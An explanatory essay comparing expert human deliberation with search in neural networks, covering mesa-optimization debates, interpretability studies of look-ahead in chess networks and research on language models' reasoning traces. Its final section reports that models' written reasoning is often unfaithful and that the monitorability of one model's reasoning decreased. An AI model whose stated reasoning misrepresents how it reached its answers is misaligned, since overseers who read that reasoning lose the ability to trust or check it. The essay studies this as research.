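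Vendrov answered that humans succeed because they use language and imitation to accumulate knowledge over generations, not because individuals are especially good at search. His example of skill without search was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which he thought very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before acting. The commenter agreed that culture matters but objected that heuristics are not enough to build a steam engine unless someone has first acquired the right ones by long trial and error. The commenter added that people built steam engines without selectively breeding better engineers over generations.

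Scholars of culture have made a case similar to Vendrov's. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, criticize the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that innovation comes from the built-in algorithms or processing power of individual brains. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which successive "generations" of participants improved a simple physical device, though none of them understood why it worked. Students of physics and engineering did no better than the other participants.

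This supports Vendrov's claim that individuals can inherit good solutions they couldn't have worked out themselves. But a group that tries variations and keeps the better ones is evaluating candidates, so culture may still involve search, spread over many people and generations. Training could do this searching for a network. The commenter is therefore right that the heuristics must come from somewhere, but this doesn't show that a trained network has to search when it acts.

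The inventor can also take years and use notes, tools and failed prototypes, while the grandmaster has one second. A forward pass is more like the grandmaster's second. A language model that writes a reasoning trace, or an AI that keeps notes between tasks, has some of the inventor's advantages, so Vendrov's fixed budget for a single pass does not limit it in the same way.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

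Look-ahead search and general-purpose search can each occur without the other, as a few cases show.

| Case | Look-ahead search? | General-purpose search? |
|---|---|---|
| A master recognizes the bishop sacrifice in one second | Little or none | No |
| A tree search written only for chess chooses a move | Yes | No |
| A shopper fits a trip into a full calendar | Little | Yes |
| An engineer imagines how several new designs would work | Yes | Yes |

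Vendrov and Wentworth no longer disagree about human problem-solving once look-ahead is distinguished from general-purpose search. Wentworth says that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agrees and adds that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. That estimate fits de Groot's findings on grandmasters, although strong masters search far more in harder positions. A network that works like Wentworth's shopper could satisfy both Vendrov's prediction of little look-ahead and Wentworth's prediction of general-purpose search.

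In the comments, TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" instead of "search", because "search" makes people think of listing candidates. Oliver Sourbut thought Wentworth's definition was too broad and preferred to require that a system propose something and then evaluate it, though he allowed that one proposal can be enough if the heuristics are good. By his standard, a fire commander who imagines a single action and approves it is deliberating properly, but by Vendrov's it would hardly count as search.

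The dispute about AlphaZero's policy network is harder to explain away. The commenter who mentioned steam engines said that it "definitely performs search", while Vendrov expected that it did not. The network only plays board games, so it has no general-purpose search, and whether it looks ahead is a question of fact. Vendrov then loosened his definition to include systems that behave as if comparing solutions, especially in situations unlike their training. Search would then depend partly on behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define it by internal structure.

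Alignment researchers still disagree about what training favours. If it favours compact programs, a network is more likely to learn Wentworth's general procedure, but if it mainly favours good answers with fixed resources, the network is more likely to learn specialized heuristics. Evidence from human experts can't settle this, because evolution and practice produced their abilities under different constraints. Researchers would have to find out whether a network uses the same mechanisms for different problems, and whether it still does so when the goal changes.

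No one has fully explained how so few layers can hold the results of so much search. In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, says he has always found it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network can do this in Go. The network might recognize patterns that make most of the search unnecessary, or it might do a shortened version of the search within its layers.

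## Do chess and Go networks work like expert players inside?

Eric Jang's puzzle about the ten-layer Go network is partly a question of fact. Researchers can measure how well such a network plays without its tree search, and since 2024 they have also looked inside a few chess networks to see how those networks choose moves.

### How strong is a network without its search?

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, also learned by playing against itself. Its network had a rating of 3,055 without tree search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* claims that this is above the best human players, which would make the network superhuman even without search.

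The claim does not fit the other ratings on the same scale. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Google DeepMind (2017) puts the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, at about 4,800. The players' own ratings can't be read from these results, but *truth from zero* (2017) places the full AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best humans, so the best humans must be a little under 3,700. The network alone was about 600 points weaker than the best humans and would win about 3% of its games against them. It was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, so it could probably have beaten a European champion but not a world champion.

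The mistake barely weakens the essay's argument, which depends only on the network playing well without tree search. But by the same ratings, AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 points weaker without search.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. The researchers had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations, using the resulting 15.3 billion examples. In blitz games on the website Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps because the two player pools differ, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, or because humans resign lost positions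 that programs play on. Memorization can't explain the network's strength, since it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

This program is less "searchless" than it sounds. Each forward pass evaluates one move, so the program needs about 30 passes per turn and then picks the move with the highest value. By Vendrov's standard, comparing 30 candidates is at least a little search, although the program never explicitly plays out a reply. It also uses Stockfish when it estimates that its five best moves all have more than a 99% chance of winning. Without this help, it may switch from one winning plan to another and sometimes fail to win, because it has no record of its earlier moves, while a human blitz player can remember the plan.

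More recent networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The table compares it with the earlier programs. Its two ratings come from a separate tournament, in which Monroe and colleagues again set the 2024 transformer's rating to 2,299, so small differences between ratings from the two tournaments mean little.

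| Program | What it does each turn | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One forward pass | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero | Tree search with 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | One forward pass | 2,292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search with 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | One forward pass for each legal move | 2,299 |
| Chessformer | One forward pass | 2,374 |
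| Chessformer | One forward pass for each legal move | 2,466 |

Like blitz players, the networks play well with little or no search. But without external tree search, AlphaZero loses about 690 rating points and Leela about 570. Kasparov lost only about 68 when he had to play quickly against whole teams at once, though he could still look ahead a little.

These ratings can't show whether the newer networks have better heuristics or do more look-ahead internally. If a network does search internally, more layers should give it room for more steps. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. The network solved 79.5% of puzzles with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers stopped helping at about 16, but this is weak evidence against search because the deeper networks also had narrower layers.

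### Finding a future move inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. The network suits this question because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in each of its 15 layers. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

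The researchers needed positions that a simple heuristic would not solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook only gets there two plies later.

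Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They first made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should affect look-ahead more than a simple heuristic. They ran Leela on both versions and recorded its internal numbers. Then they reran it on the original position, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed version. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original numbers must have contained information Leela used to choose that move.

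They measured the fall in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third ply ends reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the square they had changed and the destination of the first move, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

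Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the destination square of the third ply back to that of the first. When they blocked this one connection, by setting a single number to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and seem to help work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

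Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third ply from Leela's internal numbers. It was correct 92% of the time. The probe's success shows only that the information is present, but the patching experiments show that Leela also uses it.

This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on its own later move, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the first two plies end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results are weaker in the other puzzles.

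The result resembles both recognition and look-ahead, since a strong player can remember a whole sequence of moves as one chunk. Leela may likewise have learned the sacrifice and the checkmate as one pattern, without working out that one leads to the other. The attention heads that follow piece movements suggest that Leela calculates part of the sequence, but they don't show that it compares the consequences of different moves.

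Leela is less like a person who calculates in words, because such a person usually mentions the opponent's reply. Patching the destination square of the opponent's reply had no unusual effect in Leela when it differed from the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious. Patching might also miss them, since hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

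### Longer lines and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to lines of five and seven plies. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which plies end on the same square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent captures on the square where the first move ended, and the third ply goes elsewhere. The three plies all end on the same square in 111 and on three different squares in 123.

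The head in layer 12 matters most in puzzles of type 112. Two heads in layer 11 matter more in type 111, and no single head has a strong effect in type 123. Whether checkmate is near also changes what some heads do. The fifth ply has a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223 and hardly any in type 11233.

But the network uses partly the same method for each case. The same head in layer 12 also helps with the fifth and seventh plies, and the effect of a later ply depends on the squares of the plies just before it, much as it does for the third. The seventh ply seems to be near the network's limit. A probe identified its square with low accuracy, though it did better than on a network with random weights.

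Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study positions with an alternative line. When he interfered with the squares that belonged to one line, the network often switched to the other. This is closer to look-ahead search than a signal for a single line is, because search requires more than one candidate. But the same result could occur if the network had only recognized two patterns, each suggesting its own first move. Weakening one pattern would leave the other stronger, even if the network had not compared where the moves lead.

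Campitelli and Gobet found that human players also search differently depending on the position. Seven plies is close to 6.8, the average length of the longest line for de Groot's grandmasters, but de Groot counted moves that players mentioned aloud, while Cruz found a faint internal signal in selected puzzles. The human studies also don't show anything like Leela's use of different components depending on whether two moves end on the same square.

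### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Leela could contain a signal for the right line and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied this with the logit lens. The technique takes the numbers after one layer, skips what the remaining layers would add and feeds the result to the output stage. This shows which move Leela would choose if it stopped there.

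These early answers improve from layer to layer, but unevenly. In a tournament between them, the answer after the first layer had a rating of 609, compared with 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. This is unlike progressive deepening in de Groot's players, who returned to the same move and followed it further.

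Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the correct lines ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

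Leela showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. The third ply's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela's separate estimate of who is winning also favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. The network therefore played the wrong move despite containing much of what it needed to find the right one.

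Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety causes the failures. They compared the moves favoured by each layer and found that early and middle layers give more weight to attacking the opponent's king, while late layers give more weight to protecting one's own. To test whether the preference is the cause, they identified the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats. They used a method called steering to push the numbers the opposite way in the second-to-last layer, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

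The result supports their explanation, but steering did more than recover suppressed answers. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Across that set, 519 more puzzles came out right and 129 that had been right came out wrong. Steering seems to favour bold moves generally, and bold moves tend to succeed in puzzles. So the 71.7% is better evidence that caution contributes to the failures than that the network had already fully calculated each recovered answer.

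When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so those targets would not favor caution in these positions. Such positions are probably so rare in training that the network applies a preference that works in ordinary games. Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, but that layer also adds nearly 600 rating points, so removing it would make the network much weaker overall.

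The *Einstellung* effect is the nearest human parallel, since it also involves a usually reliable habit that leads a strong player to miss a better move. But most of the players who showed this effect had never thought of the better move, whereas Leela's failure is more like that of a player who sees a sacrifice but is afraid to play it. The players in Moxley and colleagues' experiment also abandoned many of their first ideas, but their final moves were better on average.

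### Turning up the skill setting

Unlike Leela, which learned to win, Maia-3 learned to predict the moves people play. Monroe and colleagues built it with the Chessformer design, and its largest version predicts 57.1% of moves in online blitz games. Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can imitate weak or strong players with the same weights.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this setting to ask where in the network the work happens. The study, from September 2026, examined a version with eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Litman removed each attention head in turn and recorded how much the network's score for a certain move changed. He then calculated an average depth:

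average depth = Σ *ℓ* *m*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> / Σ *m*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

Here *m*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the total change from removing the heads in layer *ℓ* one at a time. If this total is 3 in layer 2, 1 in layer 6 and 0 elsewhere, the average depth is 3. If the total in layer 6 rises to 3, the average depth becomes 4, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Litman mostly studied forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. When he raised the rating setting from 700 to 2,500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. It rose at every 100-point step. Litman notes that the direction matches the finding that human players plan more deeply as their expertise grows.

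The resemblance may come only from using the word "depth" in two senses. Planning depth is measured in plies, not layers, and a network can use a late layer to recognize a pattern in the current position. Moves with no tactical purpose also shifted to later layers, and so did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. If the shift reflected look-ahead, longer checkmates should show a larger shift. Litman compared each solution with the network's best alternative and found extra shifts of 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. Sacrifices showed no clear extra shift, although they had produced the strongest signs of look-ahead in Leela.

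Individual heads suggest a different human parallel. One early head contributes about the same amount at every skill setting. Two later heads contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest setting as at the lowest, and one of them seems to pick out squares from which a knight could attack two pieces. This looks more like the finely differentiated patterns that Bilalić and colleagues attribute to the strongest players than like a longer line of thought. The differences between settings don't reflect learning, because the weights are the same at every setting. To test for look-ahead, someone could repeat the patching experiments on Maia-3 to see whether future moves matter more at higher settings.

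### Human candidates and a separate search

The program Matilda (Carlson, 2026) is designed to separate recognition from calculation. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves that a person of a given rating might play. Stockfish then searches each of them, and a small third network uses the results to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Like Maia-3, Matilda is meant to predict the human move rather than find the best one.

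Carlson's error on a move is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the move the person played. In blitz games by players rated at least 3,000 on Lichess, its average error was 18.5% lower than Maia-3's. If Maia-3 gave a move a probability of 0.40, an error 18.5% lower would correspond to a probability of 0.47. Carlson predicted 66.1% of the moves correctly, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3.

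With blitz and slower games combined, the error fell by less than 1% for players rated 2,500 to 2,800, by 4.3% for those rated 2,800 to 2,900 and by 21.9% for those above 3,000. The jump at 2,800 is partly due to the design, because Carlson had Stockfish analyse blitz positions only from that rating upwards. A better test compares two smaller versions trained on the same data, one with Stockfish's results and one without. Including the results reduced the error by 2.3% at 2,800 to 2,900, 5.1% at 2,900 to 3,000 and 9.6% above 3,000. The reduction was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

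Carlson concludes that the search captures the calculation strong players do, particularly in the phase that de Groot called investigation. But Stockfish's results only show which moves are good, not how a player found them, so they would also help predict a master who recognized the right move at once. Maia-3's rating setting is also unreliable above about 2,600, so Stockfish may be making up for its weak recognition. Separating these explanations would require other evidence, such as how long players thought about the moves that Stockfish helped to predict.

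Players who secretly use engines would also make Stockfish's results look useful. Carlson removed known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which made up at least three-quarters of his raw data above 3,000. He also repeated the experiment in Go. Search made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but it reduced the error by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The earlier group played before AlphaGo's matches with top professionals, so they can't have learned their moves from AlphaGo.

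Matilda's division of labour resembles a chess player's, but a person chose it, so it is not evidence that a network would learn it. Its search is also quite unlike a master's. Matilda considers 16 first moves, whereas the masters in Gobet's Swiss sample considered about three. In chunking theory, recognition suggests moves at every ply, but in Matilda, Maia-3 suggests only the first moves and Stockfish searches the later ones by its own method.

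### Was the one-second grandmaster a good guide?

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted a messy mix of heuristics and search-like steps, which turned out to describe Leela well. Leela's look-ahead depends on which squares are involved, uses partly different components in different puzzles, and can be overridden by a general preference for safe moves. Researchers have not found a separate part that lists candidate moves and examines them one by one.

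The grandmaster argument was a poorer guide to how much look-ahead to expect. Someone who took it to mean that a forward pass only responds to the current position would not have expected a move two plies later to affect Leela's choice so strongly, or traces to remain at the seventh ply. But a real grandmaster might also recall a whole line within the second. The comparison fits either result, so its success is less impressive.

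The evidence is also narrow. All three studies of look-ahead used essentially the same Leela network and tested it mostly on puzzles chosen to reveal look-ahead. They examined mainly the squares where pieces land, so they could have missed a search that represents threats or plans in some other form. Because Leela plays only chess, experiments on it can't test the essay's prediction that GPT-3 uses different mechanisms for chess and Go.

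It is still unknown whether Leela's network is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because nobody has shown that it chooses between lines of play by comparing their outcomes. A direct test would keep the moves of a line the same and change only the network's internal estimate of the final position. If Leela searches, lowering that estimate should make it choose a different first move.

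## Do language models that reason in writing deliberate like experts?

Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for easy and hard moves, but a language model that writes a reasoning trace can take more steps on a harder problem. The model runs a new forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) and can reuse intermediate results it has written down. If each pass has 50 steps, as in Vendrov's illustration, a trace of 1,000 tokens would allow up to 50,000 steps in sequence.

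Reasoning in writing helps language models perform better. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a task in which they had to gather evidence and then decide, and found that extended reasoning mattered most for strong performance. Models also tend to write more on questions that models answer less accurately without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) compares that accuracy with the number of tokens a reasoning model uses on the same question. The rank correlation was about −0.7 for OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of the five models tested.

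Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) that online chess players also think longer in positions where it helps more.

### Do models write more where people think longer?

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven tasks. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while the most went to puzzles that require inferring how a colored grid changes and applying that change to a new grid.

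Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with human response times. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which corresponds to roughly a third of the variance. The correlation across tasks was 0.97, but it is less informative because it rests on only seven averages, and almost any measure of effort would put simple sums and grid puzzles in the right order.

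Some of the match between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning could come from the length of the problems, because people need more time to read a longer text and a model may write more about it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for length statistically. He asked 120 people which of two hypotheses better explained a pair of observations. In one item, the observations are that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that something later has to pass for part of the act. The hypotheses are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance (the right answer).

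Seven reasoning models had correlations of between 0.23 and 0.55 with human response times. People and models also found the same items hard. People were right on 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of those it got wrong. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and was only told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which Arthur could not reliably distinguish from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. So it is uncertain how much of the match comes from training a model to reason.

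The pattern also appears in tasks that have no right answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to judge online content. Models and people both put in more effort when the cases were alike in important respects, which presumably made the cases harder to tell apart.

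### What the correlation leaves out

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that a trace can be long without helping the model reach its answer. They varied the length of the traces that the model GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. In a sample of 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer with two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models were only reproducing a pattern in their training examples, where harder problems came with longer solutions.

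Hu and Wang use a larger set of sums to defend the correlation. They gave two models easier and harder versions of the sums, for example with and without carrying a digit, at three settings of reasoning effort. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down in sums written with numerals, but not in sums written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths showed the same difference. A model that had only learned to write long answers to hard-looking problems would be unlikely to match people in such detail.

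They also cite an experiment that counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. Smaller models trained on a reasoning model's traces still wrote long traces, but the correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the correlation, it should not have fallen.

Hu and Wang learned less from the effort setting. Correlations with human times were almost the same at all three levels, but the traces for arithmetic also barely changed. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting mainly imposes an upper limit.

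None of this shows that people and models solve the problems in the same way, since any method that adds numbers digit by digit takes more steps for longer numbers. One critic points out that a bird and a car can behave alike in some respects without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues have replied that their claim concerns the demands of the problems, not the algorithm used to solve them. Comparing algorithms requires reading the traces.

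### Turning a trace into a search tree

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. Language models' training data probably contains much less about this game than about chess, so the models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

The researchers held a tournament with 27 entrants. Three models entered twice, at different effort settings. Every pair of entrants played four games, for a total of 1,404. The entrants included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning traces. The analysis therefore covers the 14 entrants with complete traces, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and GPT-OSS. The leading models of autumn 2026 are newer than any of these.

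Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 read 9,696 traces and list every move that each trace explicitly examined. Suppose a model writes that it could play on square A or D, and that the opponent might answer A by playing on B or C. These moves form a tree with two branches, A and D, and two replies under A. Its breadth is 2, the number of candidate first moves, and its depth is 2, because the longest line is a move and a reply.

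To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each entrant. The researchers measured agreement as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree)

so a single edit to a tree of 20 moves gives 0.95. The average was 0.956. GPT-5 got the depth right in 98.6% of traces and the entire tree in 75%, and most of its mistakes were small. It missed somewhat more moves at greater depths, but added about as many that weren't there. Errors of this kind are too small to account for the main results.

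### Wide trees and short lines

Models whose traces contained larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also produced larger trees and won more often at its high effort setting than at its medium one. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence for search, since the weights were the same at both settings. But the higher setting also lets the model write more of everything else, including a more careful reading of the board.

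Breadth and depth tended to increase together, so the researchers used a regression to separate them. Breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, *p* = 0.0025), but depth did not once they controlled for breadth (−0.015, *p* = 0.82). The regression provides no evidence that depth helps, but with 14 entrants and two correlated measures, it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Gobet's Swiss masters did nearly the opposite, considering fewer first moves than weaker players and following them further. The better models in this tournament seem to have benefited from considering more first moves, perhaps because their first ideas were less reliable than the masters'. In the trees transcribed by hand, about 70% of all moves were candidate first moves.

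The lines were also short. Each entrant's average maximum depth was between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues estimated four to six plies for people. The gap is only approximate, because the human figure is an estimate from players' moves, while Chen and colleagues counted only what a model wrote, and a model might also look ahead within its forward passes, as Leela seems to. The human figure is also the length of the best line, while the models' is the length of the longest line, which can't be shorter, so measuring both the same way might widen the gap.

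### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

A model could write out a long line of moves and then ignore it when choosing what to play. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move the model chose from the tree of moves in its reasoning. They scored positions with much the same features as van Opheusden and colleagues, such as two or three pieces in a row, and compared several ways of using the scores.

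Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the trace also mentions replies that lead to positions worth 0 and 2. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and its only reply leads to one worth 1. A full-tree rule assumes the opponent will pick the best reply, so it values A at 0 and B at 1 and prefers B. A myopic rule looks only at the position right after each first move and prefers A. A third rule mixes the two. For a position *s* with the opponent to move, it calculates

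*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)*h*(*s*) + *γ* min *V*(*s*′)

where *h* is the immediate score, *s*′ stands for the positions after the replies, and *γ* is the weight on everything deeper. In the example, A is worth 3 − 3*γ* and B is worth 2 − *γ*, so the rule switches to B when *γ* exceeds 0.5.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule in 512. The best value of *γ* was close to zero for every entrant. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic one.

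The result partly depends on how one scores positions. When the researchers used a more general set of features, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule, but *γ* rose to 0.21 and 0.44 for the two GPT-OSS-120B entrants and 0.23 for one DeepSeek model. The comparison may also be biased against the full-tree rule. If a trace explores the model's preferred move further than the others, the rule lowers that move's value to account for the opponent's replies but leaves the values of unexamined moves unchanged. The rule would then predict the model's choice badly even if the model had used what it wrote about the replies.

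An experiment with three of the models avoids this problem. The researchers deleted parts of a trace, had the model choose its move again using the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed.

| What they deleted | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Only the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The decision and everything about the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
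| The decision and the chosen move's branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs on the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The trace influenced the choice, since the move often changed when the text about it was removed. Restoring only the paragraphs about the first move brought back almost all the original choices, and also restoring the text about the replies added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models generate deep look-ahead but don't act on it.

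That conclusion is a little too strong. A paragraph that mentions only the first move can still contain a judgment, such as that the move looks strong, which the model may have reached by working through the replies. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the result of the look-ahead without the steps that led to it. The experiment does show that the model didn't need to reread the deeper lines to decide.

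The models also repeated their original move in 40% to 68% of turns after everything about it was deleted from their written reasoning. They may have found it again from their description of the board and its threats, or within the forward passes that produced the answer. Either would be closer to recognition than to search. Models also won more if their choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats. This too would be closer to recognition, because a player who notices that the opponent has three in a row and is about to move doesn't need to simulate the reply to know the game is lost.

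Acting on shallow look-ahead can be sensible if a model loses track of the pieces after a few imagined moves, because trusting its evaluation of the final position would then do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues offer this as one explanation. Another is that thinking takes effort, so people learn to drop the kind that doesn't help them decide, while a model under no such pressure keeps writing it.

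In this game, then, the models resemble experts less than they resemble the people in Collins and colleagues' experiments, who looked about one ply ahead in games they had never played. This may reflect the game as much as the models, because experts in one field are also beginners in most others. The tournament can't show how a model reasons about mathematics or programming, on which it has had far more training. There is some evidence of shallow habits beyond this game, though. The Decoder describes an analysis of more than 170,000 traces from open reasoning models, which found that the models relied heavily on simple default strategies as tasks became harder.

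### Is a reasoning trace "System 2"?

Many researchers describe a model's written reasoning as System 2, Kahneman's name for slow, effortful thinking, and its direct answers as System 1. The comparison is older than today's reasoning models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, from 2023, tested models on trick questions, both with and without written reasoning. In one question, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its final size in 60 days, and the model has to say when it was half that size. The correct answer is 59 days, although 30 is tempting.

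The label partly fits, because a written trace has counterparts to both features that Evans and Stanovich use to define deliberation. It serves as a working memory, and it can describe the board after a possible move without changing the real board. It holds much more than a person's working memory, however, since a model can look back at a line it wrote thousands of tokens earlier.

Dividing a language model into two systems is misleading, because the same network, with the same weights, produces both the direct answer and the written reasoning. A model's "System 2" therefore consists of many runs of its "System 1". Length is also not a reliable sign of deliberation, just as Evans warned that speed is not a reliable sign of intuition. A long piece of reasoning may contain a careful comparison of moves, or a decision followed by several paragraphs in its favour.

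Above all, the label assumes that the trace is the process that produced the answer. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* states that in genuine inference, the reason has to be the decisive cause of the conclusion. A program that calls two sentences contradictory whenever only the first contains a negation may be right on every example in a particular set, but it hasn't inferred anything from what the sentences mean.

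Models' written reasoning often falls short of expert deliberation. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake*, found that many written steps don't contribute to the answer. On math questions, the share is between 30% and 60%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models often keep writing after a probe can already read their final answer from their internal activations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which is how much an observer can learn about the model's behaviour by reading it.

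Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's accounts of their own thinking have similar faults, and de Varda and colleagues defend their work with this comparison. But psychologists have always been able to treat what a player says aloud as separate from the thinking, because De Groot's grandmasters would have been calculating whether or not they spoke. If a reasoning model stops writing, it loses the extra forward passes as well as the record of them.

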